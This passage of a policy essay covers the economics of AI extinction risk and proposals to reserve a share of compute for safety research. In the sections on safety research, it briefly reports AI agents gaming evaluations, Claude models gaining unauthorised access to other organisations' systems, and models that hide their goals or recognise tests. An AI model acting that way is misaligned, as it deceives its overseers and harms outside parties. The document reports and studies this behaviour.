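King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that quoting a p(doom) is a poor way to warn people. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, so attaching one to a claim that already sounds strange makes both easier to dismiss. Campaigners persuaded the public to worry about climate change and nuclear war mostly without such numbers. King adds that a high p(doom) now signals membership in the group of people worried about AI, which makes honest discussion harder.

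People also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for the label. Details can also get lost when estimates are repeated. Shendruk, while criticising Hubinger's estimate, shortened its ten-year timeframe to "by 2030".

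Words have the same weakness, however. Hickman cites a study in which 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases about likelihood in widely different ways. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that a number at least shows quickly whether someone rejects the danger altogether or accepts it and disagrees about what to do. Hubinger's figure got attention, and Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers the following week. A rough number is good enough for this purpose if the speaker names the outcome and the period, and it doesn't matter whether the number is 10% or 15%.

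### Ranking risks

To rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war, a government needs only the order of the risks, which stays the same if forecasters exaggerate every risk tenfold. The order can change if they exaggerate some risks more than others, which is likely when one estimate comes from physics, as with asteroids, and another from intuition. But few extinction risks are as well understood as asteroids. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that any cause of extinction would have to be historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented, so all these estimates are deeply uncertain.

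Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both ranked AI as the top priority for extra funding, although their estimates of its risk were very different. The estimates are reliable enough to place AI among the most serious risks, but not to rank it exactly.

### Setting a budget

A budget depends on how much the money would lower the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Even Yudkowsky objects to the term partly for this reason. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes him as saying that a useful probability has to depend on what people do. He would rather ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. One reader replied that any policy leaves some risk, so the answer still needs a probability.

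Estimating the effect of a policy is harder than estimating the risk. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that scientists can calculate the danger from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Some measures could also backfire. Grossi describes a world that cuts funding for AI research after a disaster and later faces a powerful system with only outdated methods of controlling it.

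Averaging the two groups' estimates gives a risk of 10%, while the geometric method gives 1.6%, so a budget proportional to the risk would differ by a factor of six depending on the method. No single figure is reliable enough to set the amount. The range is still useful for ruling out some budgets, because one that would be too small even if the risk were 0.1%, or too large even if it were 20%, is wrong on both groups' estimates.

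## How much safety spending a given risk would justify

A safety budget is worth raising as long as the next dollar reduces the risk of extinction by an amount worth more than a dollar. Suppose one $100 billion programme would lower a 20% risk of extinction to 19.99%, and another would lower a 1% risk to 0.5%. The second programme would do fifty times as much good, even though the risk it addresses is one-twentieth the size.

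US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. There are about 340 million Americans, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $340 billion to the United States alone. A $1 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers that chance by more than 1 in 3.4 million. The total risk affects this calculation only indirectly, because a programme can usually lower a large risk by more than a small one.

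### The spending condition

Economists find the best budget by looking at the last dollar in it, which should buy exactly a dollar's worth of survival:

(fall in the probability of extinction from one more dollar) × (value of survival in dollars) = 1

If we multiply both sides by the amount spent and divide by what is left for consumption, we get the form used by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*:

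s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s is the share of income that goes to lowering the risk, so 1 − s is the share left to consume.
- η (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ (delta) is the probability of extinction that remains at that level of spending.
- V is the value of people's remaining lives, divided by what they consume while they are paying.

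Jones starts with rough values. He supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by a relative 0.01%, for instance from 1% to 0.9999%, so η is 0.01. He takes δ to be 1%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year, so he sets V at 180. The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP.

That answer is right if people pay for a single year. If they have to pay for ten years to get the same reduction in risk, V is only 18, because they give up ten times as much consumption to save the same number of lives. The share of GDP worth spending then falls to 0.18% a year.

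### Jones's estimate for the United States

A person whose life is valued at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year, assuming the measure is certain to remove the whole risk. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit the disease, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

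None of this places any value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

Jones's full model adds three assumptions about what spending can do. The first is that spending can remove at most half of the risk. The second is that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it. The third is that people have ten years to spend before the disaster happens or the danger passes. With a 1% risk, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year. The table shows how this figure changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

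| Change to the assumptions | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

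He also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including risks between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it.

### One case by hand

Half of a 0.5% risk, or 0.25%, is removable. Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million because people will have fewer years left to live in ten years' time, then discounts it slightly, which makes a life worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing the 0.25% is therefore worth 0.0025 × 120 = 0.30, or 30% of one year's GDP.

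Jones's shortcut subtracts 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 20% to account for the limited effectiveness of spending, which leaves 10% of GDP. The exact solution of his equation is 8.3%.

The 8.3% figure in the March 2025 version of the paper means spending 8.3% of GDP every year for ten years, or 83% of one year's GDP in total, on something worth at most 30%. The figure is too high because the paper counts income and spending in ten-year blocks but values life as if each block were one year, which makes survival look ten times as valuable as it should.

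With consistent units, the recommended spending for a 1% risk is zero. Under Jones's assumptions, spending a full year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $8.5 trillion. The recommendation also falls to zero in every other case in the table except the one that counts a future generation, where it falls to about 5%.

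The shares in Jones's table are correct for risks ten times as large as those listed. A 5% risk, the median answer to several of the AI Impacts questions, would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year.

### How much depends on effectiveness

Jones assumes that removing half of the removable risk costs $31 trillion. This looks very pessimistic. It is also a guess, and the amount of spending justified depends heavily on it. The table below shows solutions to his equation in consistent units, first with his assumption and then with spending a hundred times as effective, so that 1% of a year's GDP (about $310 billion) removes half of the removable risk. All other assumptions match his baseline.

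| Risk if nothing is spent | Best share of GDP per year, Jones's effectiveness | Best share, a hundred times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 23% | 1.0% |

The risks in the first and last rows are close to the estimates of the sceptics and the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. These estimates differ 200-fold, but if spending is very effective, the budgets they justify differ only fivefold, and even the sceptics' estimate justifies spending over $60 billion a year. If spending is as ineffective as Jones assumes, the sceptics' estimate justifies no spending and the worried group's justifies nearly a quarter of GDP.

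If safety spending is more effective, the best budget can rise or fall. It rises for a 1% risk, because safety measures become worth paying for, but falls for a 5% risk, because a much smaller sum removes almost all the risk that spending can remove.

In January 2026 Jones said that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put it at 1% of American GDP or more (Gilson 2026). For a 1% risk, the second column of results gives half a percent of GDP, which is below his figure but still more than $150 billion a year. His conclusion is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks safety spending works far better than his model assumes.

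These budgets could go to anything that lowers the risk, including inspectors, secure data centres and researchers' salaries, so they don't translate directly into a share of compute. A company wouldn't choose to spend this much, because if its product killed everyone, nearly all of the loss would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Jones calls these losses to outsiders huge, and suggests taxing GPUs to pay for safety research.

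### When growth is worth the risk

The spending condition assumes that AI is coming and determines how much to spend on protection. Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), takes the danger as given and considers whether people should use AI at all.

In the simplest version of Jones's model, advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. Jones values a year of an average American's life at six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from one more year of AI is therefore equivalent to 6 × 1% = 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use AI for that year. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss rises to 12% and people should stop at once.

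As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which is how quickly an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, they should use AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

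A second version has a single gamble at the start. With a risk aversion of 2, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. Even unlimited wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because extra wealth is worth less the more a person has. But if AI also halves the death rate from other causes, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and people would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

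A 5% risk is just over the limit in the second version, so a modest reduction could make the gamble worth taking. Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until safety research has lowered the risk. People who expect great benefits from AI therefore have their own reason to pay for safety research.

### A much lower tolerance for risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026). They imagine a planner who weighs everyone's welfare and can choose whether AI takes over the economy. If the takeover goes well, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. In their main case, with a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts the takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With a risk aversion of 1, the limit is 45%.

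The low figure comes largely from how they value life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life stops being worth living. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or about $17 million for an average American. Jones uses about $250,000, based on the values that American policymakers use. A government that valued a year of life at $17 million would have to forbid many ordinary activities, such as driving.

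Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay to remove the danger. They use a risk aversion of 1 here, which makes the implied value of life much closer to Jones's. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever. This sacrifice is less extreme than it seems because consumption in their model rises eightfold in seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it means reaching each level of consumption seven years later.

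They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that only about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. But the 87.5% is the most that would be worth paying for guaranteed safety, which nobody can offer. Their calculation doesn't account for how well spending works, so the best budget may be much smaller, as it was in the hand-worked case for a different risk.

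A higher estimate of the total risk of extinction doesn't always justify spending more to reduce one part of it. *The Paradox of Doom*, by the same economists, treats extinction risk as a source of impatience, because people who doubt that humanity has a future have less reason to invest in it. In Jones's model, if other threats had an even chance of killing everyone soon, surviving AI would be worth about half as much.

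### What safety researchers do with compute

A company that reserves compute for safety lowers the risk only if its researchers can turn that compute into protection. Nobody has measured how much protection they get from it, as Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out. Gan's own model of a company that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety therefore has to assume an answer. Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for instance because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5% to 100% would then make learning only 2.7 times as fast:

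0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.7

Near the usual share, 1% more safety compute speeds up learning by about a quarter of a percent. These returns are plausible, but actual returns probably differ between kinds of research.

**Experiments on large models** have the clearest need for compute. Researchers train a model in several different ways and compare the results, and training each version of a large model takes a lot of compute. They could use small models instead, but what works on a small model may fail on a large one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues took a training method that had done very well on a 4-billion-parameter model and tried it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, where the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied the method badly, and finding out would take more experiments on large models.

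**Interpretability** means studying a model's internal workings. Researchers run the model on many texts, record the numbers inside it, and look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as truth or deception. The recording and searching use compute, and larger models produce more to record. Researchers then have to check whether a pattern represents what it seems to, and extra compute helps with that only if it can be used to run a decisive test.

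Evaluations measure whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency. A single run usually takes little compute compared with training, but tests of long tasks need many runs, and models that can reason for longer need more compute for each. Designing a test that measures the right thing is harder than running it. If a model can recognise a test, repeating the test gives a more precise measure of how the model behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use.

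**Supervision** means checking what models do while people use them, often by having a second model read the first one's work. Its cost grows in proportion to use. If the second model reads everything and costs a tenth as much to run as the first, supervision adds 10% to the inference bill.

In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and it found three incidents. It used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across relevant transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A more exhaustive search would have used more compute, but the company also needed to know where to look.

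### People, ideas or chips

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, and that they have many more exciting ideas than people to pursue them. In a later study, Anthropic researchers say the same about fixing known faults such as deception, where someone has to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix works in new situations without making the model less capable.

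These statements come from a company with an enormous supply of chips, and from people who were introducing tools to replace human labour. A university group with good ideas but no access to large models might answer differently. Within the leading companies, though, the statements are evidence against the view that safety teams mainly need more compute.

Extra compute does little for safety research if something else is the bottleneck. If a team of ten can design and interpret only twenty experiments a month, giving it enough chips for forty will leave half the chips idle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same problem for AI research in general. The scarce input could be human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers or compute for training, and adding more of the others then helps less and less.

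A deeper objection is that compute can't solve the problem even if a team has enough people. *Position* (2025), a theoretical paper on training models from human feedback, argues that companies shouldn't expect 10 or 100 times as much compute to make models proportionally fairer and more robust, because the required computation grows too fast as a model has to serve more people with different values in more situations. It recommends looking for better algorithms. This is a good reason not to rely on scaling up one existing method, but a weaker argument against giving researchers compute, because they need to run experiments to find better algorithms.

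Experimental evidence on how safety changes with model size is scarce and mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that nobody has a law for alignment like the ones that predict how capabilities improve with compute. Earlier studies found that larger models flattered users more and were easier to corrupt with poisoned training data. The paper's own experiment attacked small text classifiers with inputs designed to fool them. The compute needed to defend the classifiers to a fixed standard grew more slowly than pretraining compute. It grew as model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much (10^0.60 = 4.0).

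If every safety problem behaved this way, reserving a constant share of compute for safety would give more and more protection as models grew. But a fixed attack on a classifier is easier to defend against than a large model that is trying to hide its goals. Such a model gets better at hiding them as it becomes more capable, and no one has measured how the compute needed to catch it grows.

### AI systems that do safety research

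If AI systems can do the researchers' work, compute can make up for the shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

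Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that rate, running a thousand agents around the clock for a year would cost about $190 million, although experiments on larger models would cost much more.

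Adding agents doesn't automatically produce more ideas. When the nine agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few similar approaches. They did much better after people gave each one a different starting point.

The agents also cheated. On a set of mathematics problems, they scored well by choosing the most common answer, which was often correct, instead of solving the problem they had been given. On programming problems, they identified which model had written each solution and used that to guess whether it was right. Limiting how often they could submit answers stopped this only when the limit was extremely tight. People had to spot the tricks and exclude them, so Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

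A later experiment came closer to real use. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That solution needed just over 2,000 training examples and was about 15,000 times as efficient as the company's normal procedure.

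This result supports both sides of the argument about compute. The agent used compute to find a useful method in less than three days, which suggests that a larger reserve could now do more good than when people had to run every experiment. But the method took very little compute to apply, so safety compute may be worth most while researchers are searching for a solution and much less once they have it.

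Both experiments also had a score to improve. The Anthropic researchers chose to fix known failures partly because public benchmarks exist for them. On harder tasks, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, they say an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed because people can't reliably judge its work. On such a task, an agent rewarded for removing the signs of a dangerous plan might leave the plan itself in place, which is what Soares fears could happen with retraining.

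For now, η for compute is probably highest where people can check the results, and unknown for the problems that matter most if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. If a company sets compute aside without also hiring people to choose the problems and check the answers, its agents will probably use most of it on whatever is easiest to score.

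## Pledges and proposals to set aside a fixed share of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It aimed to solve the problem within that time and announced a team for the work, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to get far more research done.

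### How much OpenAI promised

The words "to date" fixed OpenAI's pledge at a fifth of the compute it had in July 2023, so the pledged amount became a smaller share of the company's total as it acquired more chips. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, for example, that amount would fall from 20% of the total in July 2023 to 5% two years later.

| Date | All compute (July 2023 = 100) | Reserved for safety | Safety share |
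|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| July 2024 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| July 2025 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| July 2026 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| July 2027 | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% |

Over the four years, the reserve would be about 3.7% of OpenAI's total compute. If OpenAI had instead promised 20% of its compute as it grew, safety researchers would get more than five times as much.

This is the most generous reading of the promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody set clear rules for counting the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. At 5% a year, the total would be 0.9% of OpenAI's compute over the period, under the same assumption about doubling.

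The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still deliver the full amount. In the example, delivering all of it between December 2026 and July 2027 would take about a tenth of the company's compute for those seven months. Waiting means the promise takes a much smaller share of the company's compute, but safety researchers lose years they could have used to prepare for more capable models.

### What the team received

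About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI divided up its compute every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far smaller than the promise implied. The team could ask for extra chips between allocations, but executives routinely refused. In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, the problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to AI agents, but one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

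In November 2023, Sutskever voted to fire Altman, the head of OpenAI, and he never came back to work after the company reinstated Altman. The sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of them said access to compute got worse after that, while another said it had been bad from the start. In May 2024, Leike resigned and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, less than a year after announcing it.

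Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name.

OpenAI later gave a different account of what it had promised. In a post on 1 August 2024, quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI said in a letter from the same time that the commitment had never been to a single team.

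The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the company promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described its work on the safety of existing products, including misuse and bias, as additional. The 20% is much easier to reach if all of that work counts too.

Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", which makes the promise harder to keep. In the example above, 20% of all compute in July 2027 is sixteen times as much as 20% of the 2023 stock. Windows Central then reported the commitment as "up to 20%", which turned Altman's minimum into a maximum. Kahn's sources described only what one team received, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI as a whole met any version of the commitment.

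### A third of budgets, or a third of compute

In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They repeated the call in *Science* in 2024. The proposed share is of a budget that covers salaries as well as chips and leaves out the cost of serving customers. A company could meet it by hiring many people and giving them little compute. "Ethical use" also includes work that has little to do with loss of control, such as making models less biased.

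Hinton has separately said that companies should put about a third of their computing resources into safety, which could be much more than a third of their research compute. For a company that uses 60% of its compute for customers and 40% for research, a third of research compute is 13% of the total. Setting aside a third of the total while serving customers as before would take 83% of its research compute, leaving about a sixth for capability research.

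Hinton doubts that companies would do this unless all of them had to.

### What companies did in 2026

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face breach in July. In September, OpenAI executive Mark Chen said the company was shifting 5 to 10% of its compute from training new models to safety work.

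The 5 to 10% is the size of a shift, so we can't work out safety's total share from it alone. If OpenAI had been spending 3% of its compute on safety, an extra 5 to 10% would bring the share to between 8% and 13%. The percentage could also be of training compute alone, which would make the shift smaller. Reserving chips for safety takes less away from a company's other work while a training run is paused, because some of the chips would otherwise be idle. A better test of OpenAI's priorities is how many of those chips are still used for safety once training is back at full speed.

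OpenAI has also committed to tasks that use compute, without promising a fixed share. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before each new stage of development and use. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated systems in which it trains and tests models. The company wrote that such requirements slow its releases.

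While a model is running, OpenAI checks the model's internal activity with low-compute detectors and passes anything suspicious to more capable AI agents. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this can add 20% to the compute for the inference that OpenAI monitors. The article's headline says AI companies devote 20% of their resources to alignment, but its text explains that OpenAI made no such claim.

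On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for slowing down. Anthropic, which has measured its own safety share at 6%, described its new steps in terms of weeks and staff. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

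Moving people to alignment work may help more than moving compute to it, since Anthropic's researchers have said that alignment has more good ideas than people to pursue them. But a team's size doesn't show how much compute it will get. Leike said his team at OpenAI sometimes struggled to get compute, even though it had staff.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that they proposed two shared standards, under which the limits would rise over time and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Neither standard would set aside a share of compute. They also wrote that pausing training and evaluation of the company's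 most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

The next table applies the various percentages to the same imaginary company. Of its 40% for research, three-quarters goes to training new models.

| Commitment | Share of all its compute |
|---|---|
| 5–10% of the compute for training new models | 1.5–3% |
| OpenAI's 2023 promise, after three years of yearly doubling | 2.5% |
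| 5–10% of all compute | 5–10% |
| Monitoring that adds 20% to all customer inference | 11% |
| A third of research compute | 13% |
| A third of all compute | 33% |

A promise of 20% can therefore be worth less than a promise of 10%.

### Laws, bills and the White House Accord

The best-known AI laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, don't require companies to set aside a fixed share of compute for safety. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage the most serious risks appropriate resources, including compute, but the Code doesn't set an amount.

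In the US Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply rules like California's and New York's nationwide. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's first summary of the bill, in *AI #179 Part 2*, it would require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would create an emergency power to shut systems down. He doesn't mention a minimum share of compute for safety, and he notes that the bill doesn't require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any set level.

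*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a stricter law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. It doesn't include a fixed share of compute for safety among them. Mathur explains that regulators could block a model's release, or even its training, if they found the risk unacceptable. A company would have to do enough safety work to satisfy them, whether that took 2% of its compute or 40%. This approach addresses the risk more directly than a fixed share does, provided that regulators can tell whether a model is safe.

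The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in autumn 2026, has no legal force. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements the US government negotiates with companies over foreign investment, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. OpenAI's 2023 promise would have failed the same test, because outsiders could not check or enforce it.

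More recent promises also give some reason for caution. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the same blogger, thezvi, argues that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them all the promised access, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

### What a share costs a company that acts alone

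A rough calculation shows why Hinton expects companies to hold back. Suppose that every company's compute doubles yearly, that progress depends only on the compute for capability research, and that one company gives a share s of that compute to safety while its rivals give nothing. It falls behind by this many years:

log₂(1 / (1 − s))

| Share given up | Time behind rivals |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 months |
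| 10% | 1.8 months |
| 20% | 3.9 months |
| 25% | 5 months |
| 33% | 7 months |

A company that keeps up the share stays that far behind but doesn't fall further back each year. Daily Sabah quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese ones. On these assumptions, a leading company that gave up a third of its compute would lose its place among US companies and perhaps its lead over China. Giving up 5 to 10% would delay it by one to two months. Anthropic's six-week delay is about as long as the delay from an 8% share.

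The true loss to the company is probably smaller, because some safety research also improves products, and progress depends on ideas and data as well as chips. A reputation for safety can also attract staff. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says those companies often then take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead. thezvi objects that a company trying to stay in the lead also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

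A legal requirement would remove most of the disadvantage among the companies it covered, but it would not apply to companies in other countries unless their governments also adopted it.

### Whether the exact number matters

OpenAI gave no calculation to support 20%, and one third looks like another round number. Gan's model can be used to compare the shares, though it rests on assumed returns. In the model, learning about safety is 1.5 times as fast with a 20% share as with a 5% share, 1.6 times as fast with 25%, and 1.8 times as fast with one third.

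Raising the share from 20% to a third therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth but nearly doubles the time that a company acting alone falls behind. On these rough assumptions, the argument for moving from a few percent to 20% is much stronger than the argument for going further. The comparison would change if the most important experiments were too large to run with a smaller share.

A target can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary. NATO's old target of spending 2% of GDP on defence wasn't calculated from what each country needed, but everyone could see which countries had missed it. The EU Code's standard of "appropriate resources" is easier to defend in theory, but it is much harder to hold anyone to it.

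### A fixed share or one that rises with capability

A fixed share gives safety researchers more compute every year if the company's total is growing. Whether the share should rise depends on how quickly the need for safety compute grows, which is unknown for models that hide their goals. If the safety compute needed scales as total compute to the power a, the share needed scales as total compute to the power (a − 1). A company that needs 10% today and later has a hundred times as much compute would then need about 4% if a is 0.8, or about 25% if a is 1.2.

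One way to deal with this is to make the share depend on what models can do. For example, a proposal from November 2026 would require a 25% share once AI reaches a set benchmark score. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also gives 25% as an example minimum for safety research, though as part of a plan to slow development.

These triggered shares resemble the "if-then commitments" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. People can sign such an agreement without settling how near the danger is. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will reach the trigger would expect a 25% share to use 2.5% of compute on average, while someone who sees a 90% chance would expect it to use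 22.5% but would also think the precaution more necessary.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a looser version for AI that automates AI research. Governments would first specify when such automation is likely to pose severe risks. If AI passed that threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The proposal includes no percentage, and Fist and colleagues warn that it will be impossible to carry out unless governments prepare now.

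The main weakness of a trigger is that research takes time. If a company waits for a dangerous ability to appear before it funds the research, it may have to choose between stopping for a year and going ahead without the results. Benchmark scores can also rise faster than anyone planned for. For instance, a trigger at 50% on FrontierMath would have seemed distant to Todd, but AI had passed that score by September 2026.

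Companies may also get around a trigger, for example by choosing which version of a model to test. OpenAI suggests setting thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It says it will publish its own progress on perplexity. Perplexity is harder to argue about than a list of dangerous skills, but it measures general ability, not danger. Post-training could make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity.

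A company may also abandon the commitment as the trigger gets closer. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models reached a set level of capability and it couldn't be sure they would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later it delayed a training run even though no pledge required it to. Companies sometimes take costly precautions without a binding promise, but outsiders can't count on that.

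Setting aside a modest fixed share of compute now, and a larger one once AI reaches a set level of capability, would let safety researchers start before AI becomes dangerous. Sceptics would have to accept the larger share only if AI became as capable as others predict.

### Relabelling

Any minimum share gives companies a reason to classify more of their work as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback serves both safety and the product, so a company could count all of it, half of it or none. Monitoring takes more compute as use grows, so if it counts as safety work, a company could reach its target by selling more, without running any more experiments.

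Security raises a similar problem. Anthropic trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters, built to prevent theft of the models. The clusters reduce a real danger, but counting all their chips as safety compute would classify the training of the next, more capable model as safety work.

Teams can relabel projects as safety work without being dishonest, since many projects have more than one purpose and each team has an interest in describing its work favourably. A company has less room to relabel work if its pledge specifies which research will receive the compute. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, but Altman's version a year later covered safety efforts of every kind.

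## Taking safety compute from customers or from capability research

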